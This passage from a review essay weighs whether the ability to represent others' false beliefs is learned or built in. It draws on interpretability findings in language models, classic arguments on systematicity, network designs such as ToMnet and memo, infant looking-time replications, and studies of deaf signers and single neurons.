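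The same searches found no study that follows the internal mechanism through training, and all the checkpoint studies described here measure only answers. Such a study is possible because Steele and colleagues found a value slot and routers in OLMo 2 7B, whose checkpoints are public. Researchers could repeat the search for the routers at each checkpoint, with untrained networks and random subspaces as controls. If the router for beliefs appeared just as the word "thinks" began to favour the original location, it might be little more than a signal for "not actual". If it appeared earlier, or if its effect depended on what the character had seen, the model would have learned something closer to a representation of belief.

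## Arguments and designs for built-in structure

OLMo 2 tended to name the garage as where David thinks the wine is, which is right if he missed the move. It also named the garage for Marta, even though she had moved the wine herself. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that we should expect neural networks to have gaps like this. They thought people lack such gaps because human thoughts consist of reusable parts.

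### The argument from systematicity

Their own example is that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Applied to belief, the argument is:

1. Anyone who can think that Anna believes Ben can also think that Ben believes Anna.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Structured symbols explain it. The two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
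4. A neural network has no such parts, so it could have the first thought and lack the second.
5. Therefore the mind is not organised as a neural network, although a network might be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the property in the first premise systematicity. They compare a mind without it to a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn also bet that animals are systematic, so that a creature able to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

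The claim about networks is clearest for one that has a separate unit for each proposition. Such a network can have a unit for "Anna believes Ben" without having one for "Ben believes Anna". Dividing the propositions into roles doesn't help if the network has separate units for "Anna as the believer" and "Anna as the one believed", because the units have nothing in common except the name in their labels.

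A designer could make sure that every network with one of these units also has the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only stipulates systematicity, whereas a theory has to identify a mechanism that produces it. The only such mechanism they knew of was a system of structured symbols. They did not expect learning to produce systematicity, because they saw learning as a way of modelling how often things occur together, and a network's experience of Anna may differ from its experience of Ben.

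Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either, because a program could contain a rule that only Anna may fill the role of believer. The argument is about which outcome needs a special explanation. A symbol system is systematic unless a rule like this is added, but a network of unrelated units needs an extra mechanism to become systematic.

Smolensky's tensor products challenge the fourth premise because they give a network vectors whose parts can be recovered. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma that remains. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if it explains systematicity by implementing structured symbols, it isn't an alternative to them.

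This dilemma concerns how the mind is organised, not where that organisation comes from. If a network acquired structured symbols in training, Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the mind is a symbol system, but the network would show that the symbols don't have to be built in.

### Rules that apply to anyone

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the complaint more precise in work collected in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In one example, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. When it receives an odd number such as 1111, it tends to output 1110, whereas people who see the same examples readily answer 1111.

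The error follows from how such a network learns. Training changes the connection from unit i to unit j by an amount proportional to:

xᵢ × δⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of the sending unit and δⱼ is the error signal at the receiving unit. The input unit for the last digit is always 0 in training, so its connections never change, and the output unit for that digit learns to stay at 0. Learning to copy the other digits doesn't help the network copy the last one, because each digit has its own connections.

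Marcus concluded that the mind must have operations over variables, which are rules such as "the output is x" that hold whatever x is. He claimed that a network needs some way of implementing these operations, not that networks can't have them. Attributing beliefs seems to require such a rule. For example, anyone who last saw the wine in the garage and has learned nothing since thinks it is there. A network with separate input units for David and Marta might learn this about David but not Marta.

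The network that Wu and colleagues trained on short programs did learn to treat variables alike, including in combinations withheld from training. This is an easier test than Marcus's, in which the digit 1 never appeared in the last place during training. A test for beliefs equivalent to Marcus's would use someone who appears in the training stories but never as the person whose belief is in question.

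Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered the challenge with a different kind of training in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave people a few examples of made-up words, some of which stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. The participants then had to follow instructions that combined the words in new ways. After training on many small problems of this type, a standard transformer did about as well as the participants. The words changed meaning from one problem to the next, so memorising them didn't help, and the transformer had to learn to combine whatever meanings it was given.

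This is strong evidence that a network does not need built-in symbols to recombine parts systematically. But the method did not extend to some longer and more complex structures that were missing from the training. Lake and Baroni also chose training problems that only recombination could solve, so the choice of training data can supply structure that a designer leaves out of the architecture. With ordinary text, though, a language model can often predict the next word without recombining anything, which may be one reason for the errors about Marta.

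### What three designs supply

Leslie's theory gives the most specific structure, with fixed places for an agent, an attitude, an anchor (the real cup) and a description ("it is blue"). Separating the anchor from the description lets two people have different beliefs about the same cup and keeps facts about the cup out of Anna's beliefs. The structure is also systematic from the start, since anyone can fill the place for the agent. But Leslie describes a data structure, and a network would still need a way to store it, such as a tensor product or a set of pointers.

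ToMnet, the network from *Machine Theory of Mind* that learned to predict simulated agents, has much less built-in structure. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it one module that summarises an agent's character from its past episodes, and another that summarises its present mental state from the current episode. A third module uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. This design separates an agent's lasting traits from its current state, but it doesn't separate beliefs from desires, and training determines what each summary contains. The designers called the second summary a "mental state", but that name doesn't show that the network represents a belief there. ToMnet also predicts one agent at a time, so it never has to bind two beliefs to two people.

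Melanie Sclar and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2023 with SymbolicToM, a program that works alongside an existing language model. As a story proceeds, the program maintains graphs of what each character believes and what each thinks the others believe. When something happens, it updates only the graphs of the characters who witness it. To work out where Ben thinks Anna will look, it selects the graph for Ben's view of Anna's beliefs, retrieves the relevant sentences, and asks the language model a simple question about where the object is.

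This improved the answers of several language models on false-belief stories without any further training. The models could answer once the program had tracked the characters' beliefs, so the improvement is no evidence that they can represent beliefs themselves. The method also needs many graphs. Four characters require four graphs for their own beliefs and 12 more for what each thinks another believes, and every further level multiplies the number again.

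### A network that learns when to listen

Gregory Caza and Alistair Knott's infant word-learning network falls between these extremes because it learns part of what it needs to represent what someone says. Caza's earlier model, in *The role of social-pragmatic cues in word learning* (2009), used reward to connect word learning with joint attention, which means looking at what another person is looking at (unrelated to attention in a transformer). That model reproduced the rapid growth in vocabulary at around 18 months.

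The later network, which Knott describes, simulates infants of about 10 to 18 months. It has units for concepts such as MUMMY, CAT, TALK and RUN, and two networks that can activate them. The *experience mode* network connects the concepts to perception and action, and the *verbal mode* network connects them to the sounds of words. A third network, the controller, determines when verbal mode is switched on.

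An infant perceives a stream of simple events while hearing a stream of words. Most of the words have little to do with what the infant is perceiving, so learning from the whole stream is slow. But when the infant notices its mother talking and follows her gaze to a running cat, the words "cat" and "run" are still in its short-term memory of sounds as the concepts CAT and RUN become active. The moment just after someone starts talking is therefore a particularly good time to learn words.

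Nobody tells the controller this. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The controller switches verbal mode on at random. The network predicts words from the active concepts and compares them with the words it has heard.
2. An accurate prediction earns the controller a reward, and an inaccurate one a smaller punishment. Nearly all the early predictions are wrong, but there is enough randomness for verbal mode to keep coming on.
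3. The network slowly learns a few words. Its predictions are then more often right just after someone has talked, so the controller gets more rewards at those moments.
4. The controller learns to switch verbal mode on after perceiving a talking action and at no other time. The network now learns from cleaner data, which makes its predictions better and the rewards more reliable.

Caza and Knott compared this network with a version in which verbal mode was always on. That version learned at a roughly constant rate. The network with a controller learned more slowly at first, because verbal mode was on only about half the time, but its learning sped up considerably once the controller had learned when to turn verbal mode on.

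After training, Knott changes how the modes work. Verbal mode now switches experience mode off, and words can activate concepts as well as be activated by them. When the network perceives Mummy saying that the cat runs, the concepts MUMMY and TALK are active first. They cause the controller to switch to verbal mode, and Mummy's words then activate CAT and RUN. Because the two propositions are never active in the concept units at the same time, the network can't mix up who talks and who runs.

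The order of the two states links the utterance to its content, and so does the fact that the same sounds the network perceived as Mummy's talking also activate CAT and RUN. The link is not a further symbol.

### Does it meet the requirements?

A report that Mummy says a cat is running should not make the network accept that a cat is running. Knott answers that MUMMY TALK comes from perception, while CAT RUN comes only from words. If the network accepts as true only what it represents in experience mode, it accepts that Mummy spoke but not that a cat is running. This rule is an assumption, as Knott acknowledges, because the network has no mechanism for accepting anything as true. Knott also built in the switch that turns experience mode off, so the network did not learn it through training.

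He explains opacity by making the content depend on the words. "The cat" and "the Prime Minister's cat" may refer to the same animal, but a network may not have learned to connect them to the same concept. This sensitivity to wording is part of what opacity requires, but it doesn't ensure that the content reflects how the speaker thinks. Suppose Lois says that Superman is strong, and the listening network has a single concept for Superman and Clark Kent because it has learned that they are the same man. Her words then activate that one concept, and the network loses the distinction Lois makes between them.

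Binding is also incomplete, because MUMMY is no longer active while CAT and RUN are. If Daddy then says that the dog jumps, the network can answer who said what only if it also has a memory that preserves the order of the states. But the design partly resembles what Steele and colleagues later found in language models. The same concept units hold what the infant perceives and what someone says, much as a value slot has one format for believed and real colours, and a separate signal determines which of the two sources is in use.

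### Why each attitude would need its own circuit

Saying is unusual among attitudes because it can be partly seen and heard. Anyone who knows the language can recover the content from the speaker's words, whereas beliefs and desires must be inferred from many sources, such as faces and behaviour. Knott therefore proposes "X says that P" as a precursor of "X believes that P". The general pattern would be a state containing a person and an attitude, then a change of mode, then a state containing the content.

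Each attitude would involve a different change of mode. REMEMBER might open the concept units to long-term memory, and WANT might make them represent an intention. Knott assumes that the network would need hard-wired circuits for each attitude. He doesn't argue for this at length, but it fits how the network learns. The controller learns when to use existing pathways, and its training couldn't create new ones. Knott cites neuroscientific evidence that memory retrieval involves a special mode with its own circuits, but he offers no such evidence for believing or wanting.

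The same attitude might even need different circuits for oneself and for others. To represent its own desire, a network could connect the concept units to its own planning system. To represent Mummy's desire, it would need a way to infer that desire from what she does, and perhaps a special store for other people's mental states.

Nesting is the other open question. Knott imagines an agent who is in verbal mode to speak and then activates ME WANT. The concept WANT should produce the word "want", but it is also supposed to trigger a change of mode, which may take the agent out of verbal mode in the middle of the sentence. To avoid this, the network needs a way to mention an attitude without carrying out the operation that goes with it. Nothing in a sequence of states marks where an inner report ends, either. After "Mummy says that Daddy says that the cat runs", a further state such as DOG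 JUMP could belong to what Daddy says, to what Mummy says, or to what the infant sees.

### Theories of mind as programming languages

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose that a person's understanding of other minds resembles a small, specialised programming language. The idea comes from Fodor's language of thought, but they suggest a separate language for each domain instead of one general language for all thinking. Their example is memo, a language they built for modelling social reasoning, whose basic statements include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses".

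On this view, thinking about a particular situation means writing a program. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. The program contains a block that begins "Zoe: thinks", with a model of Ali's choice inside it. In Zoe's part of the program, "Ali's bar" refers to where she thinks he is, not where he is. These "thinks" statements can be nested to any depth.

Memo also rules out some mistakes. In a general-purpose language for probabilistic models, a programmer can easily write a model in which Zoe, who is uncertain where Ali is, goes to wherever he is. Chandra and colleagues show that such a program runs without an error and predicts a nearly 100% chance that they meet. Memo rejects the equivalent program before running it. Because insulation is part of the language, programmers don't have to add it to each program.

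A programmer supplies facts about things like bars and distances, which aren't built in, so memo's fixed theory of minds can apply to any kind of situation. In a prototype, a language model supplies the facts instead. It writes a memo program with the relevant facts when asked where one friend thinks another goes to university, and ordinary code when asked about driving times.

Chandra and colleagues make a simpler language, memo-junior, by removing "thinks" and a related statement. They use it to model a three-year-old who sees that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend will expect to find in it. The closest statement available in memo-junior is that the friend *knows* what is in the box, so the model, like a typical three-year-old, predicts that the friend will say "a pencil". A model written in the full language predicts "sweets".

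The match between memo-junior and three-year-olds is partly by design, because memo-junior leaves out the one statement that can express a false belief, on the assumption that this is what three-year-olds lack. It is more interesting that memo-junior can still represent desires. "Thinks" must contain a description of a whole situation, whereas "wants" requires looking ahead in the program to what might happen next. A child with this language could think that Anna wants the cup to be blue but not that she falsely believes it is, which would explain why children attribute desires earlier than beliefs. It would also limit Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise, because a mind could freely recombine people and contents but not attitudes.

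Chandra and colleagues suggest that a child might learn part of the language rather than be born with all of it. The child might try out the new statement, find that it predicts people's behaviour better, and keep it despite the added complexity. The idea for the statement could come from hearing words like "thinks", or from noticing a pattern that recurs in many existing programs. They have not yet built a model that learns this way. Such a learner would still need some built-in range of possible languages to choose from, and they leave open what that range is.

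Their proposal describes what a mind represents but not how a network would represent it. In that respect, it is more like Leslie's theory than Caza and Knott's network.

| Design | Supplied in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie's theory | Places for agent, attitude, anchor and description, and basic attitudes such as BELIEVE | What fills the places in each case |
| ToMnet | Separate modules for character and current mental state | What each module's summary contains |
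| SymbolicToM | A graph for each character and rules for updating it | Nothing about beliefs |
| Caza and Knott's network | Concepts, two pathways to them, and a rule for rewards | What words mean and when to switch pathways |
| Memo | "Knows", "wants", "thinks" and the rules for combining them | Nothing so far, though Chandra and colleagues suggest how the statements might be learned |
| Ordinary transformer | Attention | What to store, match and retrieve |

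### Is a transformer a blank slate?

The last row invites an objection. If a transformer learns to keep track of Anna's and Ben's beliefs, it has had help, because attention can already look things up by their content. Without the softmax step, an attention head with query q computes:

output = Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i. If the keys are people's vectors and the values are colours, this is the same formula that Smolensky's method uses to retrieve what Anna thinks from a table of tensor products. The network therefore has the formula for binding and retrieval before training begins.

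Attention also avoids the problem in Marcus's copying example, where each digit had its own connections, so learning about one didn't help with another. A transformer uses the same matrices at every position, so what it learns about matching a person to a colour in one part of a text is available in every other part. This also weakens another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments, that adding memory to a network means adding units and connections, which turns it into a different machine. When a transformer reads a longer text, it gets more positions to store things in, but its weights stay the same.

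Transformers therefore don't learn to bind from nothing, as the objection says, but attention does little on its own. Before training, the matrices that produce queries and keys are random, so a question about Anna wouldn't reliably match the word "blue". In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe, the match works because earlier layers have copied markers for the character and the object to the right tokens. The network that Wu and colleagues trained had attention from the start but still relied on the first-line shortcut for thousands of steps. Attention also doesn't include anything like Leslie's roles.

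Networks without attention can show whether the built-in lookup is necessary. The recurrent network in Monner and Reggia's *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* had to store up to 12 object-property pairs before it received the sentence it had to interpret. Earlier networks by Robert Hadley and colleagues had done similar tasks, but with built-in units for exactly the combinations they needed. Monner and Reggia's network had no such units, so it had to learn its own way of binding. In reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, they argue that the network does use symbols, but that these symbols are patterns of activity it learned in training.

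Networks can therefore bind without attention. Binding may still need built-in help, because many recurrent networks contain gates that multiply one signal by another, and multiplication is the core of Smolensky's and Plate's methods. The researchers also provided the labels marking which properties belonged together.

The objects in those scenes had colours and sizes but no beliefs. ToMnet, which uses convolutional and recurrent networks without attention, did deal with false beliefs. But neither model had to keep Anna's beliefs separate from Ben's.

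## What humans show about learning and innateness

Leslie proposed an innate mechanism to explain how people understand minds, and evidence about children can help test it. If infants attribute false beliefs before they can talk, they can't have learned to do so by talking with others about what people think. If people who grow up with little language attribute false beliefs late or not at all, learning probably plays a large part. Researchers have reported both findings, but the evidence from infants looks weaker now than in 2005.

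### Infants who seem to expect false beliefs

In the standard false-belief task, children must follow a story and answer a question, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to belief. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) instead measured how long infants looked at an event, assuming that infants look longer at things they don't expect.

The infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box that stood near a yellow one. Twice more, she reached into the green box as if to get the toy. Each infant then saw one of four events:

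| Event | Where the toy ends up | Where the actor should think it is |
|---|---|---|
| The actor watches the yellow box move and return. The toy stays where it is. | Green box | Green box |
| The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box. | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| The toy moves to the yellow box while the actor can't see it. | Yellow box | Green box |
| The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box. It then moves back while she can't see it. | Green box | Yellow box |

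Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused. In all four conditions, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should *not* have thought the toy was. The effect was about as clear for false beliefs (F = 16.69) as for true ones (F = 14.49), where F compares the predicted difference with the variation among infants. However, only seven of the 56 infants saw each of the eight combinations of event and reach.

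The last event in the table rules out some simple explanations. The toy was in the green box, and the actor had always reached there before, but the infants seemed to expect her to choose the yellow one.

The infants could still have relied on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon give two reasons for preferring their own explanation. First, they assume children are born with an abstract system for interpreting behaviour, which is the point in dispute. Second, in further experiments, infants predicted where an actor would search even when she had to infer the toy's location from clues. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, also report a result that the rule doesn't explain. While one person was away, another moved her ball from a box to a cup, then told her when she returned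 that it was in the cup. Infants looked longer if she reached for the box, even though she had last seen the ball there.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that infants may simply look longer at whatever is less familiar. In the last event in the table, the infants had seen the actor reach into the green box several times, but had more recently seen her watch the toy go into the yellow box, so a reach towards the yellow box might have seemed more familiar. Researchers could test this by varying the delays and the number of earlier reaches.

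Even if infants do represent false beliefs, they may not link them to particular people. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, changed the actor during the task and found that 16-month-olds attributed the first actor's belief to the new actor. OLMo 2 made a similar error when it attributed David's outdated belief to Marta. These infants had not bound the belief to its holder, which is one of the five requirements.

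Insulation may develop gradually too. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) reports that nine-month-olds seemed to remember an object as being where someone else falsely believed it was. At 18 months, infants' pupils widened more when the object reappeared from a place that should have been empty, as if they remembered its real location. But this difference lasted less than a second and was absent from the average over the full five seconds.

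### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Other studies of young children used anticipatory looking, which records where a child looks just before someone acts. A well-known example is a 2007 study of two-year-olds by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated it with 160 children, using the original videos as far as possible. The team included two of the original authors. Only about half the children looked where the person was about to act, even when they could predict her action without considering her beliefs, so the method couldn't test whether children attribute false beliefs.

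Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds several tasks that required no verbal answer. They could not replicate the earlier results for anticipatory looking or for a task in which children interacted with an adult. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) did replicate an earlier finding about both looking and interaction, but their 81 children were more than three years old on average.

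The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes Baillargeon, Southgate and several researchers whose replications had failed. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The full manuscript is in Zimmer's dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025).

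The researchers began with the difference between knowing where something is and not knowing, which is simpler than false belief. Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a tunnel with two exits, each leading to a box. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear saw this move. In the ignorance condition, it didn't see the mouse enter either box. The bear then entered the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers recorded which exit the participants watched.

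Someone who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit in the knowledge condition. The table shows the share of looking time spent on that exit rather than the other one, calculated from the estimates in the manuscript:

| Participants | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as predicted, but the toddlers did the opposite. According to the researchers' analysis, the toddlers' results were about 21 times more likely if the bear's knowledge made a difference than if it made none. Older toddlers did not clearly do better than younger ones.

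In simpler trials, where the mouse stayed in one box and the bear saw everything, the toddlers tended to look at the correct exit, so this was not another case of children failing to anticipate anything.

The toddlers may have found it hard to follow both animals. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between it and the bear about 2.5 times on average, and toddlers only about 1.3 times. But toddlers who did this more often were no better at anticipating the bear's action. The researchers also suggest that the toddlers may have reasoned in a much more sophisticated way, realising that the bear was ignorant and expecting the mouse to help by revealing itself. The researchers stress that they thought of these explanations only after seeing the results.

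ManyBabies 2 used a different measure from Onishi and Baillargeon's and included no false-belief condition, so it doesn't refute their finding. But a child who can represent that someone is wrong about an object's location should also be able to represent that someone doesn't know where it is. Until researchers can explain the toddlers' results, looking times are weak evidence for an innate concept of belief.

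### Language and false belief

Deaf children can help researchers separate the effects of language from those of age. Children with deaf parents usually learn to sign from birth, whereas many with hearing parents have little access to a full language for years. In a 2007 study, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those who learned to sign from deaf parents did as well on false-belief tasks as hearing children. Those with hearing parents were behind, even on tasks that required little language.

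A more extreme case comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language that younger children later developed further. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults from the first group used few signs for mental states and generally failed a picture-based false-belief task. Younger signers from the second group did much better, despite having had about ten fewer years to observe other people. When the researchers returned about two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had also improved.

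The groups were small and not randomly assigned. But the task required little language, so the older signers' difficulty probably wasn't just in expressing what they understood. Decades of ordinary social life had apparently not been enough for them to develop an understanding of false beliefs.

Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) found more direct evidence that language can have this effect. They randomly assigned 60 preschool children who had failed false-belief tests to three kinds of training. One group practised sentences such as "the boy said that he kissed Grover" in situations where he had actually kissed someone else. Another practised false-belief tasks, and a control group practised relative clauses, as in "the boy who has red hair". Afterwards, the children trained on "said that" did better on false-belief tasks, although their training had been about speech rather than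 thought. The control group did not improve on these tasks.

This fits Knott's suggestion that "X says that P" is a precursor of "X believes that P", since both require insulation. But the children had also repeatedly seen a person's words differ from the facts, so the experiment can't show that grammar alone caused the improvement. The group trained on false-belief tasks also improved on them without mastering the "said that" sentences, so learning this grammar is not the only way to improve.

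Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Dack combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven in a 2007 meta-analysis. The average correlation between language ability and false-belief performance was 0.43, so one accounted for about 18% of the variation in the other. A correlation remained when the researchers controlled for age. Early language also predicted later false-belief performance better than early false-belief performance predicted later language. Trott, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that not all evidence of this kind is causal. For example, parents who talk more with their children may also do other things that help them understand people.

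Children begin to learn words like "know" and "think" well before they pass the standard task. Another study in Zimmer's dissertation found that children as young as 27 months already distinguished the two words and preferred the speaker who claimed to know. Earlier research had found that children could show this in words only from about age four or five. Children can therefore draw early on the same contrast that may lead language models to associate "thinks" with being wrong.

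### Two systems or a skill learned from others

Two accounts try to explain how infants could succeed at 15 months when three-year-olds fail the standard task. On the conceptual continuity view, which Kaltefleiter (2022) describes, children can reason about minds from infancy, but three-year-olds fail the task because it makes other demands on them. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people instead have two systems. One develops early and works quickly, but only tracks simple facts such as which objects a person has seen, and where. The other develops later, takes more effort, and represents what the person believes.

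The early system could contain a record like "Anna last saw the cup in the cupboard". This record is enough to predict that she will look there, even if the cup has moved. It resembles the triples of character, object and state that Prakash and colleagues found in language models.

The two accounts make different predictions about opacity. Cognition and Culture's *Are human toddlers unable to understand the aspectuality of a puppet's belief* explains that, on the two-system view, infants should succeed only when the way a person thinks of an object doesn't matter. They might expect Anna to look for the cup where she left it, but they shouldn't take into account that she doesn't know the cup is the wedding present.

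Attempts to replicate the infant experiments give the two-system view some support. The ManyBabies 2 manuscript mentions an argument that the tasks that replicate reliably are those children can solve by tracking who has seen what. But the toddlers in ManyBabies 2 did not show this tracking, so their results are a problem for the two-system view too.

Heyes rejects the idea that evolution gave humans a special system for understanding beliefs. In 2014, she and Chris Frith compared reading minds to reading print. People inherit the eyesight, memory and learning abilities they need for reading, but they have to learn the skill from others. Similarly, adults may teach children about beliefs by talking about what people think and why they act as they do. This would explain why the older Nicaraguan signers had difficulty understanding beliefs despite their experience of other people.

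On the two-system view, the early system develops without language, but the later one might need it. An infant result that replicated reliably and could not be due to familiarity would count against Heyes's view. It would support Leslie's view only if, to produce it, infants also needed more than a record of what someone has seen.

### Neurons that respond to another person's belief

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (*Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, 2021) recorded individual neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The participants were patients, awake during surgery, who listened to short stories and answered questions about them.

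Mass General's *Single Neurons Identified That Support Social Reasoning* gives two example stories. In one, Tom sees a jar on a table and leaves, and the jar is then moved to a cupboard. The question is where Tom believes the jar is. In the other, someone photographs the jar before it is moved, and the question is where the jar is in the photograph. The activity of 42 neurons, 20% of those recorded, distinguished stories about beliefs from stories about physical representations like the photograph. Their combined activity predicted the type of story with 83% accuracy. Jamali and colleagues found no clear difference in difficulty between the two types.

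The photograph is a useful control because the correct answer in both stories is the table, where the jar no longer is, so a signal for "not actual" would not distinguish them. Steele and colleagues' experiments on routers leave open whether language models have a signal that does. Jamali and colleagues also report that the neurons carried information about the content of the other person's belief and whether it was true, which is further evidence against the possibility that they just respond to stories about people in general.

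The neurons also responded differently to other people's beliefs than to the participant's own. The brain could still represent "on the table" in the same format for both, with a separate signal for self or other. Researchers could check this by training a decoder on the contents of other people's beliefs and testing it on the participant's own. If it worked equally well, the two would share a format, much like believed and real colours in a value slot.

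According to the news site The Transmitter, the neurons encoded the correct information more often when participants answered correctly (72% of the time) than when they answered incorrectly (56%). Someone who misunderstood a story would probably have both the wrong activity and the wrong answer, so this difference doesn't show that the neurons caused the answers. Jamali and colleagues recorded the activity but didn't replace it, as researchers do in an interchange intervention.

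These neurons also do not show that humans are born with circuitry for belief. The participants had years of experience with other people and language, and experience can specialise parts of the brain. For example, adults who can read have a brain region that responds strongly to written words, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it.

### What a text-trained network can add

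A language model trained only on text lacks experiences that children have, such as following someone's gaze or playing with other children. If it attributes beliefs correctly, it must have learned to do so from the text, with whatever help its architecture and training method provide. A behaviour shown by such a model can therefore refute the claim that text doesn't contain enough information to learn that behaviour. The 14 models whose answers depended on what a character had seen are evidence that text is enough for some sensitivity to beliefs.

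Results from language models are not evidence that children learn the same way. A child who hears 30,000 words a day hears about 44 million by age four. OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens, thousands of times as many, before it did better than chance on false-belief stories. Children may need less language because they also learn from watching people, because they have built-in structure that a transformer lacks, or because they learn more efficiently in general. The comparison doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

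If a transformer needed a special module to handle beliefs, that would not show that children need built-in structure. A child's brain differs from a transformer in many other ways, so a child might manage without such a module.

Networks are more useful for testing which kind of input matters, because researchers can control everything a network reads. They could adapt Hale and Tager-Flusberg's experiment by taking a small model that fails false-belief stories and training one copy on "said that" sentences and another on relative clauses. They could test both on stories that end with an action, so that a learned response to "thinks" couldn't help. If only the first copy improved on false beliefs without getting worse on true ones, "said that" sentences would be enough to improve that model. Researchers could then use interchange interventions, which aren't possible with preschool children,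 to test whether the model uses the same subspace for what someone said and what someone believes.
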